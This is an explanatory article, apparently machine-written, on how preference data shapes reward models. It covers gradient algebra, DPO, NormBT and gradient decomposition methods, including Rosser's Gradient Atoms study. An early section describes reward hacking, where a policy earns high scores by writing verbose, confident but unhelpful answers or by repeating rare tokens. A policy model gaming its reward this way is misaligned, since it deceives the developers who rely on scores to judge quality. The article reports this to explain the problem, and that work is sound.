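# Decomposing what preference data teaches reward models into interpretable components

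## What does one preference pair do to a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Chatbot developers rely on these scores where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. They train the reward model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a mark on the better one. The comparisons usually don't include reasons. A person who picked the longer of two answers may have liked its facts, its tone or its length, but the reward model receives only the mark. Researchers have therefore begun to break the training signal down, comparison by comparison, into a small set of recurring components that a person can name. They start with the effect of a single comparison on the model, which a short calculation gives exactly.

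### Comparisons, scores and hacked scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

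The label on a preference pair carries very little information. Annotators often grade on a finer scale (eight points for early versions of Claude), but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his book that almost everyone reduces the grades to chosen and rejected before training. In one of his examples, an annotator compares the answer "Paris" with a version that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the second. That answer is longer, more detailed and more conversational, and any of these qualities could explain the label equally well. The trained model's single score combines the effects of helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's habits and the layout of the screen.

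A score like that only approximates what people want, and a policy under training will find where the two differ. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting faults in the reward instead of doing what it was meant to reward. Lambert gives the example of policies that learn to write verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well but aren't helpful. In another example, the policy repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because reward model training happened to give them a high score. Typically, the reward climbs throughout training while the actual quality of the responses peaks and then declines. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at what the reward model measures.

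### The loss and its gradient

Most reward models learn through a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a score and makes the probability that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. Write D for the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and s for the logistic function, s(D) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's probability that the chosen response wins is s(D), and the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is

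loss = −log s(D).

The loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the order is wrong. Adding the same constant to every score does not change D, so training does not determine the absolute level of the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback (2022)*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shifts the scores after training so that the demonstrations written by labelers average zero.

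Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the gradient on one pair tells how that pair pushes the model. Two steps produce it. The slope of −log s(D) with respect to D is −(1 − s(D)). And D is the difference of two scores, each of which depends on the parameters, so by the chain rule

pair gradient = −(1 − s(D)) × (gradient of the chosen score − gradient of the rejected score).

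The first factor, 1 − s(D), is the error weight, which equals the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. It is 0.5 when the two scores tie and about 0.95 when the chosen response trails by 3. When the chosen response leads by 3, the weight is about 0.05 and the pair has almost no effect. The error weight sets how much a pair counts at a given moment, but it does not reflect why one response was better.

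Any such information is in the second factor. The gradient of the chosen score is the direction in parameter space that raises that score fastest. Subtracting the gradient of the rejected score gives the direction that raises the chosen score fastest relative to the rejected one. Features the two responses share tend to cancel, so a pair of equally polite answers teaches the model almost nothing about politeness, however much the annotator cared about it.

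### A linear head on fixed representations

The second factor is easy to interpret in a simple case. The standard reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by a linear layer, called the head. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a vector h, called the representation, which is usually the network's internal state at the final token. The head computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries of h, written w · h, plus a constant that cancels in D.

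Suppose that only the head learns and the representations stay fixed. The gradient of w · h with respect to w is h itself, so a training step of size η on one pair changes the head by

η × (1 − s(D)) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

Each step adds a multiple of a representation difference to the head, so after any number of steps the head is its starting value plus a weighted sum of the representation differences of all the pairs used so far. The weight on each pair is the step size times the pair's error weight at the time of its update, so the sum depends somewhat on the order of the data. In this setting, that sum is what the preference data taught the model. If thousands of pairs share a direction of difference, their contributions add up along it.

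A preference pair can train a reward model to favor the wrong feature. Suppose each response has two features, accuracy and length, and the head starts at (1, 0), so the score depends only on accuracy. The chosen response is (0.8, 0.9), slightly more accurate and much longer than the rejected one at (0.7, 0.3). Their scores are 0.8 and 0.7, so D = 0.1. The model already ranks them correctly, but the margin is so small that the error weight is about 0.475, nearly half its maximum. The update points along the representation difference, (0.1, 0.6), so it increases the weight on length six times as much as the weight on accuracy.

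With a step size of 1, which is far larger than anyone would use but convenient here, the head moves to about (1.05, 0.29). Suppose there are two new responses, one at (0.8, 0.3) and the other less accurate but longer at (0.7, 0.9). The old head preferred the accurate one by 0.8 to 0.7, but the new head prefers the long one by about 0.99 to 0.92. The label was correct, since the chosen response was more accurate. But the responses differed more in length, and the gradient depends on the size of each difference, regardless of which one was the reason for the choice. Length in this example is a spurious feature, a property that predicts which response was chosen without making a response better. Pairs in which the shorter answer is chosen would push the head back, so the outcome depends on how the differences balance over the whole dataset.

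### Why the sum holds only locally

In practice, developers train the whole network, and the simple sum no longer holds. The backbone, the network below the head, now receives a gradient too. This gradient depends on how the two representations change with each backbone parameter and on the current head. In the toy example, a head of (1, 0) passes a gradient back through accuracy but not through length. Updating the backbone also changes the representations, so an entry of the vector may represent something different by the end of training than it did when an early difference entered the head.

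In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two datasets and found that the mean distance between chosen and rejected representations drifted considerably during training on both.

What survives is a statement about small steps. Write g(y) for the gradient of response y's score with respect to all the parameters. One small step on a pair changes the score of any other response z by approximately

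η × (1 − s(D)) × (g(chosen) − g(rejected)) · g(z).

This has the same form as before, with g in place of h. It is accurate for one step, and for a stretch of training over which the gradients hardly change. Applying it to a full run assumes that the network's features stay fixed. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) cautions that such fixed-feature theorems describe training where features change slowly and may not explain how a network learns new ones. Reward models start from a pretrained network and are usually trained on each pair only once, which should limit how far the features move, but the drift that Xie and colleagues recorded is large enough that the approximation can't be taken for granted.

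### The same gradient without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the policy before preference training. A constant β sets the price of straying. For any given reward this problem has a known best policy, and turning the formula around expresses the reward through the policy:

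implicit reward of a response = β × log(policy's probability of it / reference model's probability of it),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in D. Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, with the gradient

−β × s(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen) × (gradient of log-probability of chosen − gradient of log-probability of rejected).

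The middle factor is the error weight again, because s(−D) = 1 − s(D). The last factor makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. A method that splits pair gradients into components can therefore work on either a reward model or a DPO policy with little change.

Rafailov and colleagues consider the error weight important, and report that a version without it can make the language model degenerate. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted pairs into thirds by weight and measured, at intervals during DPO training, whether each part of the gradient pointed towards the responses the finished policy would give. In their main experiment, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, they concluded that the weight mostly guards against overfitting by reducing the influence of pairs the policy has already learned,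 and that it offers little guidance about which pairs are worth learning from. They also found that the push towards chosen responses and the push away from rejected ones partly offset each other, with the second weak at first and dominant later. On this account, what a pair teaches must come from the difference of gradients, as the algebra would suggest.

### Distant pairs push harder

In the linear-head formula, the size of a pair's update to the head is the error weight times the distance between the two representations. Two pairs that the model gets equally wrong can therefore have very different effects. Xie and colleagues argue that the distance factor distorts training, because pairs with distant representations dominate the updates and pairs with nearly identical ones have little effect.

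Their result is exact for the head. For the backbone, they prove only an upper bound, which assumes that responses with similar representations also have similar gradients and doesn't rule out a small gradient for a distant pair. In experiments, representation distance had a correlation of 0.928 with the size of the full gradient of the score difference for Google's gemma-2b-it. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.682 at the start and 0.932 after some training. When they grouped pairs with nearly the same error weight, gradient size still rose with distance within each group.

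The pairs that change a reward model least are often the ones that require care to judge. Xie and colleagues used RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, and found the smallest distances between responses and the smallest average gradients in its Reasoning category. In one pair, two short programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single character. The rejected program has an *n* where the other has a *j*, so it always returns 1. A refusal and a harmful answer, by contrast, lie far apart and produce a large gradient.

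The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its representation distance, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall scale steady. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Training pairs | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
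| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 75.24 | 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

In a repeat with five random seeds and half as many pairs, Reasoning rose by 5.16 points (±2.13), while Safety, where paired responses lie further apart, changed by −0.16 (±0.49). This fits the theory, although the uncertainty on the Reasoning gain is wide. A simpler method, gradient clipping, may provide some of the same gain. Clipping caps the size of each update, and it raised Reasoning for gemma-2b-it from 75.41 to 77.96, nearly half the improvement that NormBT achieved in the same setting. NormBT also needs its running average. Without it, Reasoning fell to 65.04, well below the score with the standard loss, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to the drift in representation distances.

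A small distance can also mean that two responses are near-duplicates with an arbitrary label, and increasing that pair's influence then amplifies noise. Xie and colleagues expect this to be rare in the curated data they used. They used only models with two and three billion parameters and one optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so it is unclear how well the figures carry over to larger reward models.

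NormBT changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. Applied to the toy pair, it would rescale (0.1, 0.6), and the pair would still teach length six times as strongly as accuracy. Xie and colleagues measured only gradient sizes. They name gradient directions, which show what a pair teaches, as a subject for later work.

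## How can thousands of gradients be split into a few directions?

A dataset of 50,000 preference pairs yields 50,000 pair gradients, each with one entry for every parameter of the model. To find directions they have in common, researchers stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix and approximate each row by a weighted sum of a few shared vectors:

gradient of pair i ≈ a(i,1) × v(1) + a(i,2) × v(2) + … + a(i,K) × v(K).

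The vectors v are the components, and the coefficient a(i,j) is the amount of component j in pair i. Different sets of vectors can fit the data equally well. For example, replacing v(1) and v(2) with their sum and difference and adjusting the coefficients leaves the fit unchanged, although a person would probably give the new vectors different names. Principal component analysis (PCA), clustering, non-negative factorization and sparse dictionary learning each add a rule that selects one set of vectors, and that rule strongly affects what a person finds in the data.

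As in the earlier toy example, the first entry of each difference vector is accuracy and the second is length. In the pairs with vectors (0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.5), the chosen response was mainly longer. In the pairs with vectors (0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0.1), it was mainly more accurate. A helpful decomposition of these four vectors would return one component close to length and another close to accuracy.

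### PCA finds the widest spread

PCA finds the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (v · d)² over all difference vectors d. Each later component maximizes the same sum among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix, which is the average of d dᵀ, where dᵀ is the transpose of d. For the four pairs, this matrix has 0.1575 and 0.155 on its diagonal and 0.04 off it.

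The top eigenvector is about (0.72, 0.70). It lies 44 degrees from the accuracy axis and accounts for 63 percent of the total squared length. A person would call it "longer and more accurate," although none of the four pairs fits that description. The other component, (−0.70, 0.72), represents greater length and lower accuracy. Accuracy and length vary by almost the same amount, so a small overlap of 0.04 is enough to turn the top component to 44 degrees. If they varied equally, any positive overlap would put it at exactly 45 degrees.

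Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the K directions that reconstruct the data with the least squared error. But it requires the directions to be at right angles, which rules out separate directions for related features such as length and detail. It also can't return more components than the vectors have entries.

In an early experiment posted on an AI alignment forum, a researcher applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to the gradients of a small digit-recognition network. In samples of 400 training steps, about 92 of the 400 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The gradients were concentrated in a minority of directions, but the researcher could only speculate about what those directions meant. One commenter asked whether he had subtracted the mean first, a question that matters a great deal with preference data. If he hadn't, the first component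 was probably just the average.

### Swapping the labels

Exchanging the chosen and rejected responses turns d into −d. The matrix PCA works from doesn't change, because the two minus signs cancel:

(−d)(−d)ᵀ = d dᵀ.

Uncentered PCA on difference vectors therefore shows how paired responses vary, not what raters prefer. The components would be the same if the raters had made the opposite choices or flipped a coin for every pair.

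The preference along a component v comes from the labels and is measured by the average of d · v over the pairs. For the component (0.72, 0.70), this average is 0.44, so on balance the labels push the head along it. For (−0.70, 0.72), the average is only −0.01, so the raters have almost no net preference about it. Ranking components by spread would still make this second component look important, because it accounts for 37 percent of the squared length.

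Centering, which means subtracting the mean difference from every vector, makes the result depend partly on the labels. The centered matrix is the second-moment matrix minus the mean times its own transpose. Swapping some of the labels changes the mean, but swapping all of them only flips its sign and leaves the matrix unchanged. In the example, the mean is (0.325, 0.3). After centering, 99.5 percent of the remaining squared length lies along (−0.67, 0.75), which trades accuracy for length, and the push towards both features is gone. For a linear head that starts at zero, that push was the whole first step of training, because every error weight is 0.5 and the step is proportional to the mean difference.

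Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, build reward heads from principal components and give a mathematical reason for it. They assume that the differences average zero, approximate the error weight for a small margin x by 1/2 + cx, and penalize large heads. Setting the gradient to zero then gives an eigenvector equation. They call the link approximate, but the bigger problem is that c is −1/4, so the equation requires a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix can't have. The only solution left is a head of zero, which makes sense because differences that average zero don't push the head in any direction. Principal components may still make useful reward heads, but this argument doesn't show that preference learning would arrive at them. Luo and colleagues also note that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary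 while a preference has a direction, so both v and −v need checking.

Labels also affect a second-moment matrix of gradients through the error weights. Each pair's gradient includes the factor 1 − s(D), so the pair counts in the matrix in proportion to that factor squared. Swapping the label changes the factor to s(D). If the model scores one response 3 points above the other, the pair counts about 400 times as much when the label contradicts the model as when it agrees. For a trained reward model, the matrix therefore mostly describes pairs the model still gets wrong, including mislabeled ones. Several of the methods below first scale every gradient to unit length, which removes both the error weight and the distance factor that Xie and colleagues studied.

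### Clustering gives each example one mechanism

The most common clustering method, k-means, places K centers and assigns each gradient to one of them to minimize the total squared distance between gradients and their centers. In the weighted sum, each pair has one coefficient of 1 and the rest are 0. This works well on the four toy pairs, with centers at (0.1, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.05). The labels also matter, because d and −d are far apart.

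If we add a fifth pair, (0.5, 0.5), whose chosen response was both longer and more accurate, k-means with two clusters assigns it to the length group and moves that group's center to (0.23, 0.53). The angle between the center's direction and the length axis grows from 10 to 24 degrees. Clustering cannot record that a pair belongs partly to both groups.

Gradient clustering for language models came out of research on scaling. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn discrete skills. To list these skills, they clustered tokens by gradient, reasoning that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients on those predictions should be similar. They took 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million parameters (not counting embeddings) predicted correctly and confidently, computed the angle between every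 pair of gradients, and used the angles to sort the tokens into 400 clusters. In one cluster, the tokens continued a numerical sequence. Most clusters grouped predictions of the same token, though usually for a coherent reason.

Michaud and colleagues said the assumption of one skill per token was likely unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contributed. They also called the method neither very principled nor scalable.

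In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) increased the sample to 100,000 tokens and clustered the gradients with k-means, because they considered comparing all pairs intractable at that size. They then examined which internal features the model used within selected clusters. One cluster, where the model predicted "to" before a verb, combined two mechanisms. Another, about continuing sequences, mixed general counting features with features that recognize particular repeated patterns.

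In the forum experiments, a team recorded every parameter update of a small language model but found the updates from whole batches too noisy to relate to the text. They had to compute the gradient for each example separately, as all the methods here do.

### Non-negative factorization only adds

Non-negative factorization approximates a matrix using coefficients and components with no negative entries. Each example is therefore modeled as a sum of parts that can't cancel one another. The toy vectors have no negative entries, so the method applies to them directly, but the answer isn't unique. The two feature axes fit the four pairs perfectly, and so do the directions of (0.1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0).

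Gradients do have negative entries. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, therefore factorize a different object. For each example they take every possible prediction, multiply the gradient of its log-probability by its own transpose, and average the results, weighting by the model's probabilities. This average, the per-example Fisher matrix F(i), describes how strongly small parameter changes would alter the model's predictions on that example. They then choose vectors h(j) and coefficients W(i,j) to minimize

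sum over examples of ‖F(i) − sum over j of W(i,j) × h(j) h(j)ᵀ‖², with every W(i,j) ≥ 0.

An example can now contain several components. To test whether the method recovers such mixtures, Matena and Raffel looked for components whose top 16 examples all had the same correct label but did not all get the same prediction from the model. They reasoned that such a component reflects a real influence on the model that other influences sometimes outweighed. The table gives the percentage of components that fit this description for a model with 360 million parameters.

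| Method | Sentiment (2 classes) | Topic (10 classes) | Intent (151 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization of Fisher matrices | 15.0 | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| Same factorization, gradient of the predicted class only | 14.6 | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Singular value decomposition of gradients | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder on activations | 0.98 | 1.0 | 6.3 |

The test rewards methods that allow mixtures, so clustering was bound to do badly. The comparison also doesn't include sparse dictionary learning on gradients.

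For preference pairs, the Fisher matrix takes a very simple form. Write g for the gradient of the chosen score minus the gradient of the rejected score. The chosen response wins with probability s(D), and the gradient of that outcome's log-probability is (1 − s(D)) × g. It loses with probability 1 − s(D), with gradient −s(D) × g. The weighted average is

F = s(D) × (1 − s(D)) × g gᵀ.

Swapping the labels leaves the Fisher matrix F of a preference pair unchanged, so F contains no information about which response the rater chose. The method also loses some of its advantage with mixtures. If g is the sum of a length part u and an accuracy part v, then g gᵀ contains the cross terms u vᵀ and v uᵀ, which no weighted sum of u uᵀ and v vᵀ can reproduce. A pair like (0.5, 0.5) would need its own component. With only two outcomes, F contains no direction other than g, which is consistent with the sentiment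 column, where the less compute-intensive gradient version did about as well as the full method.

### Sparse dictionary learning uses a few atoms at a time

Sparse dictionary learning allows a long list of components, called atoms, but penalizes using many of them at once. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies a standard form. For each data vector x, it finds coefficients z for the atoms in a dictionary W, plus an offset b shared by all the data, to minimize

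‖x − (W z + b)‖² + 2λ × (sum of the entries of z),

with no negative coefficients and every atom of length 1. A larger λ produces fewer active atoms and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty distinguishes between dictionaries that fit equally well. If a difference vector lies exactly along one atom, it needs a single coefficient of 1. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector needs two coefficients of about 0.71, which reconstruct it equally well but raise the penalty by 41 percent. If each of the four toy pairs may use only one atom, the best two atoms are about (0.18, 0.98) and (1.00, 0.08). They lie 10 degrees from the length axis and 5 degrees from the accuracy axis, and leave 0.5 percent of the vectors' squared length unexplained. The mixed pair (0.5, 0.5) can then be represented without changing either atom, with coefficients of 0.47 for the length atom and 0.42 for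 the accuracy atom.

The example suits the method because each of the four pairs is mostly about one feature. If nearly every chosen response were both longer and more accurate, a single atom for the combination would incur a lower sparsity penalty than separate atoms for length and accuracy. A push that almost all the pairs share is also a poor fit for sparsity, and may end up in the offset b, where anyone who reads only the atoms would miss it.

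According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), this line of research began with a paper by Olshausen and Field, who used sparse factors in natural images as a model of biological neurons. Interpretability researchers instead treat the activity of artificial neurons as the data and look for the sparse factors behind it.

Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains an atom that is active only while another atom is active. For example, it can't have one atom for politeness and a second for polite refusals that always appears together with the first. It would have to split them, perhaps into polite refusals and all other politeness. As the dictionary grows, it splits such categories further, and in the limit every distinct direction in the data gets its own atom. The number of atoms therefore depends more on the chosen settings than on how many things the data teaches. The proof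 concerns ideal solutions, but Dorrell found that real sparse autoencoders satisfy the conditions on their training dataset and increasingly fail them on data that differs more from it.

The penalty λ also has a large effect. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied sparse dictionary learning to the gradients of 5,000 training documents. A typical atom was active on about 2,500 documents at one value of λ and about 100 when λ was ten times higher. Another tenfold increase made every coefficient zero. Zhao recommends treating graphs built from such features as hypotheses about a model's computation, which seems right for atoms as well.

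If coefficients can be negative, as in Rosser's study, an atom's sign is arbitrary, and "longer" and "shorter" can share an atom. Non-negative coefficients require a separate atom for each, so the rater's choice determines which one is active. This is a good reason to prefer the non-negative version of the method for preference data.

### Why large models need preconditioning

In a real network, some directions are much steeper than others, and a decomposition of raw gradients would use its components to describe those directions. Preconditioning divides the gradient in each direction by the square root of the loss curvature there. With curvatures of 100 and 1, for example, a gradient of (10, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.5).

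The square root comes from influence functions, which estimate how training on one example affects the loss on another. The estimate multiplies one gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix and then by the other gradient. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that this equals the ordinary inner product of the two gradients after the square-root rescaling. Clustering or sparse coding on rescaled gradients therefore groups examples by their estimated influence on each other.

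The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 10⁸ parameters. The usual substitute is EK-FAC, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied to large language models. EK-FAC handles each weight matrix separately, building its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The eigenvectors of these two matrices give a set of directions, and EK-FAC estimates the curvature along each one from the individual gradients of many examples. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the operation as rotating the layer's gradient into those directions, rescaling it along each one, and rotating it back.

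Treating each weight matrix separately ignores interactions between layers. Using two small matrices also assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients, but *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that this is not true in practice. EK-FAC corrects the estimated curvatures for this dependence but keeps the same directions.

Almost flat directions cause another problem, because dividing by a curvature near zero can turn a little noise into a large component. *Fast Deep Hedging with Second-Order Optimization* (2024), which uses the same approximation in finance, notes that many eigenvalues of the curvature are typically close to zero, which makes inverting it unstable. The standard fix, damping, adds a constant to every eigenvalue before the inversion. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) sets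 this constant to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each part of the network. Directions with eigenvalues much smaller than this constant are all divided by nearly the same number, so their differences in curvature remain uncorrected.

Preconditioning can also remove information that matters for preferences. For a linear head whose weights are zero, the curvature matrix of the Bradley-Terry loss equals the second-moment matrix of the pair gradients. Full preconditioning then gives every direction the same spread, so PCA can no longer rank them. Clustering and sparse dictionary learning can still find groups, but the rescaled data no longer shows that the pairs differed far more in length than in politeness, for example. The raw gradients are needed to measure how strongly a component pushes the model.

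### Fewer dimensions

Storing thousands of full gradients is impractical, so researchers also shorten each one. Rosser keeps the 50 EK-FAC directions with the highest curvature in each of 136 modules, which cuts each gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. This may discard too much. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) found that restricting gradients to high-curvature directions made influence estimates clearly worse. Its experiments used two small image datasets, so it is uncertain how much worse the estimates would be for language models.

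Random projection replaces each gradient with a shorter list of random combinations of its entries. This approximately preserves inner products (by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma), which is most of what clustering needs. Marks and colleagues projected their gradients to 30,000 dimensions with a matrix of mostly zeros. On the sentiment task, Matena and Raffel got similar results with 1,024 and 65,536 dimensions, and only slightly worse ones with 128.

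After random projection, the components are expressed in random combinations of parameters, so they don't directly show which parameters to change. Matena and Raffel recover an approximate parameter direction by assuming that each component involves relatively few parameters. Combining random projection with preconditioning is harder to justify. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances between gradients doesn't guarantee that the result stays accurate when the curvature is inverted. They identify an extra error, which they call leakage, when a gradient has a part in directions where the curvature is zero.

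### Learning a direction for a named feature

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) starts with a named feature, such as gender, whereas the previous four methods find components first and leave naming them for later. To learn a gender direction, Drechsel and Herbold take a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could" and compute one gradient for predicting "she" and another for "he." An encoder compresses the gradient for the word that fits the context into a single number between −1 and 1. A decoder expands that number into an estimate of the difference between the two gradients. Adding a multiple of the decoder's output to the weights shifts the model along the feature.

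On test sentences with the same target words, the encoded number had an average correlation of 0.978 with gender across seven models. The correlation fell to 0.875 when the test included neutral words, for which the encoded number should be near zero. The correlation was usually high for religion and race too, but it dropped to 0.714 for Christian versus Muslim in one Llama model.

*The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) extended the method to sentiment, using lists of positive and negative words. The encoder also separated words that weren't in its training data, but less clearly.

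Subtracting the gradients for "he" and "she" cancels what the two predictions have in common, just as a pair gradient cancels what two responses have in common. But the two versions of the sentence differ only in a word the researcher chose, whereas two chatbot responses usually differ in many ways at once. To study length this way, a researcher would need pairs of responses that differ in length and as little else as possible. The researcher would then know that the resulting direction represents length, but would learn nothing about features they hadn't thought to name.

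## What has sparse decomposition of training gradients found?

Rosser designed Gradient Atoms to find behaviors that researchers haven't thought to look for. The method runs sparse dictionary learning on the gradients of a language model's training documents. Influence functions, by contrast, require a researcher to choose a behavior first. They then score every training document by its estimated effect on that behavior, and each new behavior needs another pass over the data. Rosser's training documents were demonstrations, each with a prompt and one good response. They included no comparisons, so the results don't directly show what a preference dataset teaches.

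As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the same analysis for the pair gradients of a reward model. Several groups have measured pair gradients for other purposes, and their results suggest some of the problems such a study would face.

### From 5,000 demonstrations to 500 atoms

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B IT, a Google chat model with about four billion parameters, on 5,000 demonstrations of arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, coding, creative writing and other tasks. Rosser used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. LoRA was applied to two of the attention matrices in each of the model's 34 layers, for a total of 2.2 million trained parameters. The gradients cover only these parameters, so the method can't detect anything the data would have taught the rest of the network.

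After fine-tuning, Rosser computed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each document. This loss is low when the model gives the demonstrated response a high probability. Rosser then used EK-FAC, as described earlier, to precondition each gradient and shorten it to 6,800 numbers. After scaling each result to unit length, Rosser learned 500 atoms from the 5,000 vectors. The analysis took about 25 minutes, not counting the time spent estimating curvature.

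To rank the atoms, Rosser took the 20 top documents for each one and compared their gradients:

coherence = average cosine similarity over all pairs of the 20 gradients.

The comparison uses the full gradients, with all 2.2 million entries and no preconditioning, so the projection to 6,800 numbers can't be the cause of a high score. A high score could still reflect a few steep directions that many documents share, a problem that preconditioning addresses. Rosser doesn't report the coherence of 20 random documents, so it is hard to tell which scores are better than chance.

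Five atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. Rosser read the top documents of the 50 highest-ranked atoms and wrote a short description of each atom. The table gives some examples.

| Rank | Description | Coherence | Active documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factual questions with one-word or numeric answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| 2 | Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| 3 | Yes/no and true/false answers | 0.647 | 156 |
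| 4 | Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| 5 | Sorting into several categories | 0.614 | 176 |
| 9 | Mixed technical (code, translations, set operations) | 0.298 | 49 |
| 16 | Code generation | 0.201 | 25 |
| 41 | Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 143 |
| 50 | General knowledge questions | 0.084 | 129 |

If the cutoff is 0.1, at most 43 of the 500 atoms (8.6 percent) are interpretable. Rosser describes most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. There are even fewer distinct behaviors, because grammar correction appears three times in the top 50 and code generation five times. We would expect such repeats from Dorrell's result on how large dictionaries split categories. A high coherence score also doesn't guarantee a clean category, since the "mixed technical" atom scores higher than the main code atom.

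Nearly all the top atoms correspond to a type of task or a format, and hardly any to a subject such as history or culture. One exception is an atom for science and math facts. Rosser connects this with earlier research suggesting that language models mostly learn procedures from their training documents. A simpler explanation may be that the task often determines the form of the answer. For example, answers to yes/no questions tend to start with the same few words, whatever the subject.

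### Steering with five atoms

Reversing the projection turns an atom into a direction in the 2.2 million LoRA parameters. If the atom represents a behavior, moving the parameters along that direction should change how often the behavior appears. Rosser tested five atoms, moving the parameters by five different amounts in both directions. Each atom had its own 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behavior and 40 were neutral. A response counted as showing the behavior if it matched a simple text pattern. For bulleted lists, the pattern was two or more lines beginning with a bullet mark.

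The table gives the percentage of responses that showed each behavior, with the highest and lowest values from the ten steered versions of the model.

| Behavior | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

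The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent is the best evidence that an atom can control a behavior, and the percentage changed steadily with the size of the step. The other increases are much less convincing. With 100 questions, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, and taking the best of ten versions makes some increase likely by chance. The gains of 5 points for missing input and 1 point for numbered lists are therefore very weak evidence.

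The decreases are larger but harder to interpret, because a damaged model also stops writing lists and yes/no answers. Large steps along the yes/no direction did make the model incoherent. The third atom, which Rosser calls "systematic refusal," concerns prompts that lack the text to work on, not harmful requests. Steering against it made the model reply "Okay." to such prompts, which counts as complete suppression but isn't much of an improvement. Rosser reports no test with random directions of the same size, so we can't tell how much of each decrease is specific to the atom. Rosser's discussion also says that all five behaviors fell to near zero, but code fell only to 28 percent.

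Coherence poorly predicted how well an atom worked for steering. The atom for bulleted lists barely passed the 0.1 coherence cutoff, yet it had by far the largest positive effect. Some of the 457 atoms below the cutoff, none of which Rosser used for steering, may therefore be useful too.

### Reward-model gradients without a decomposition

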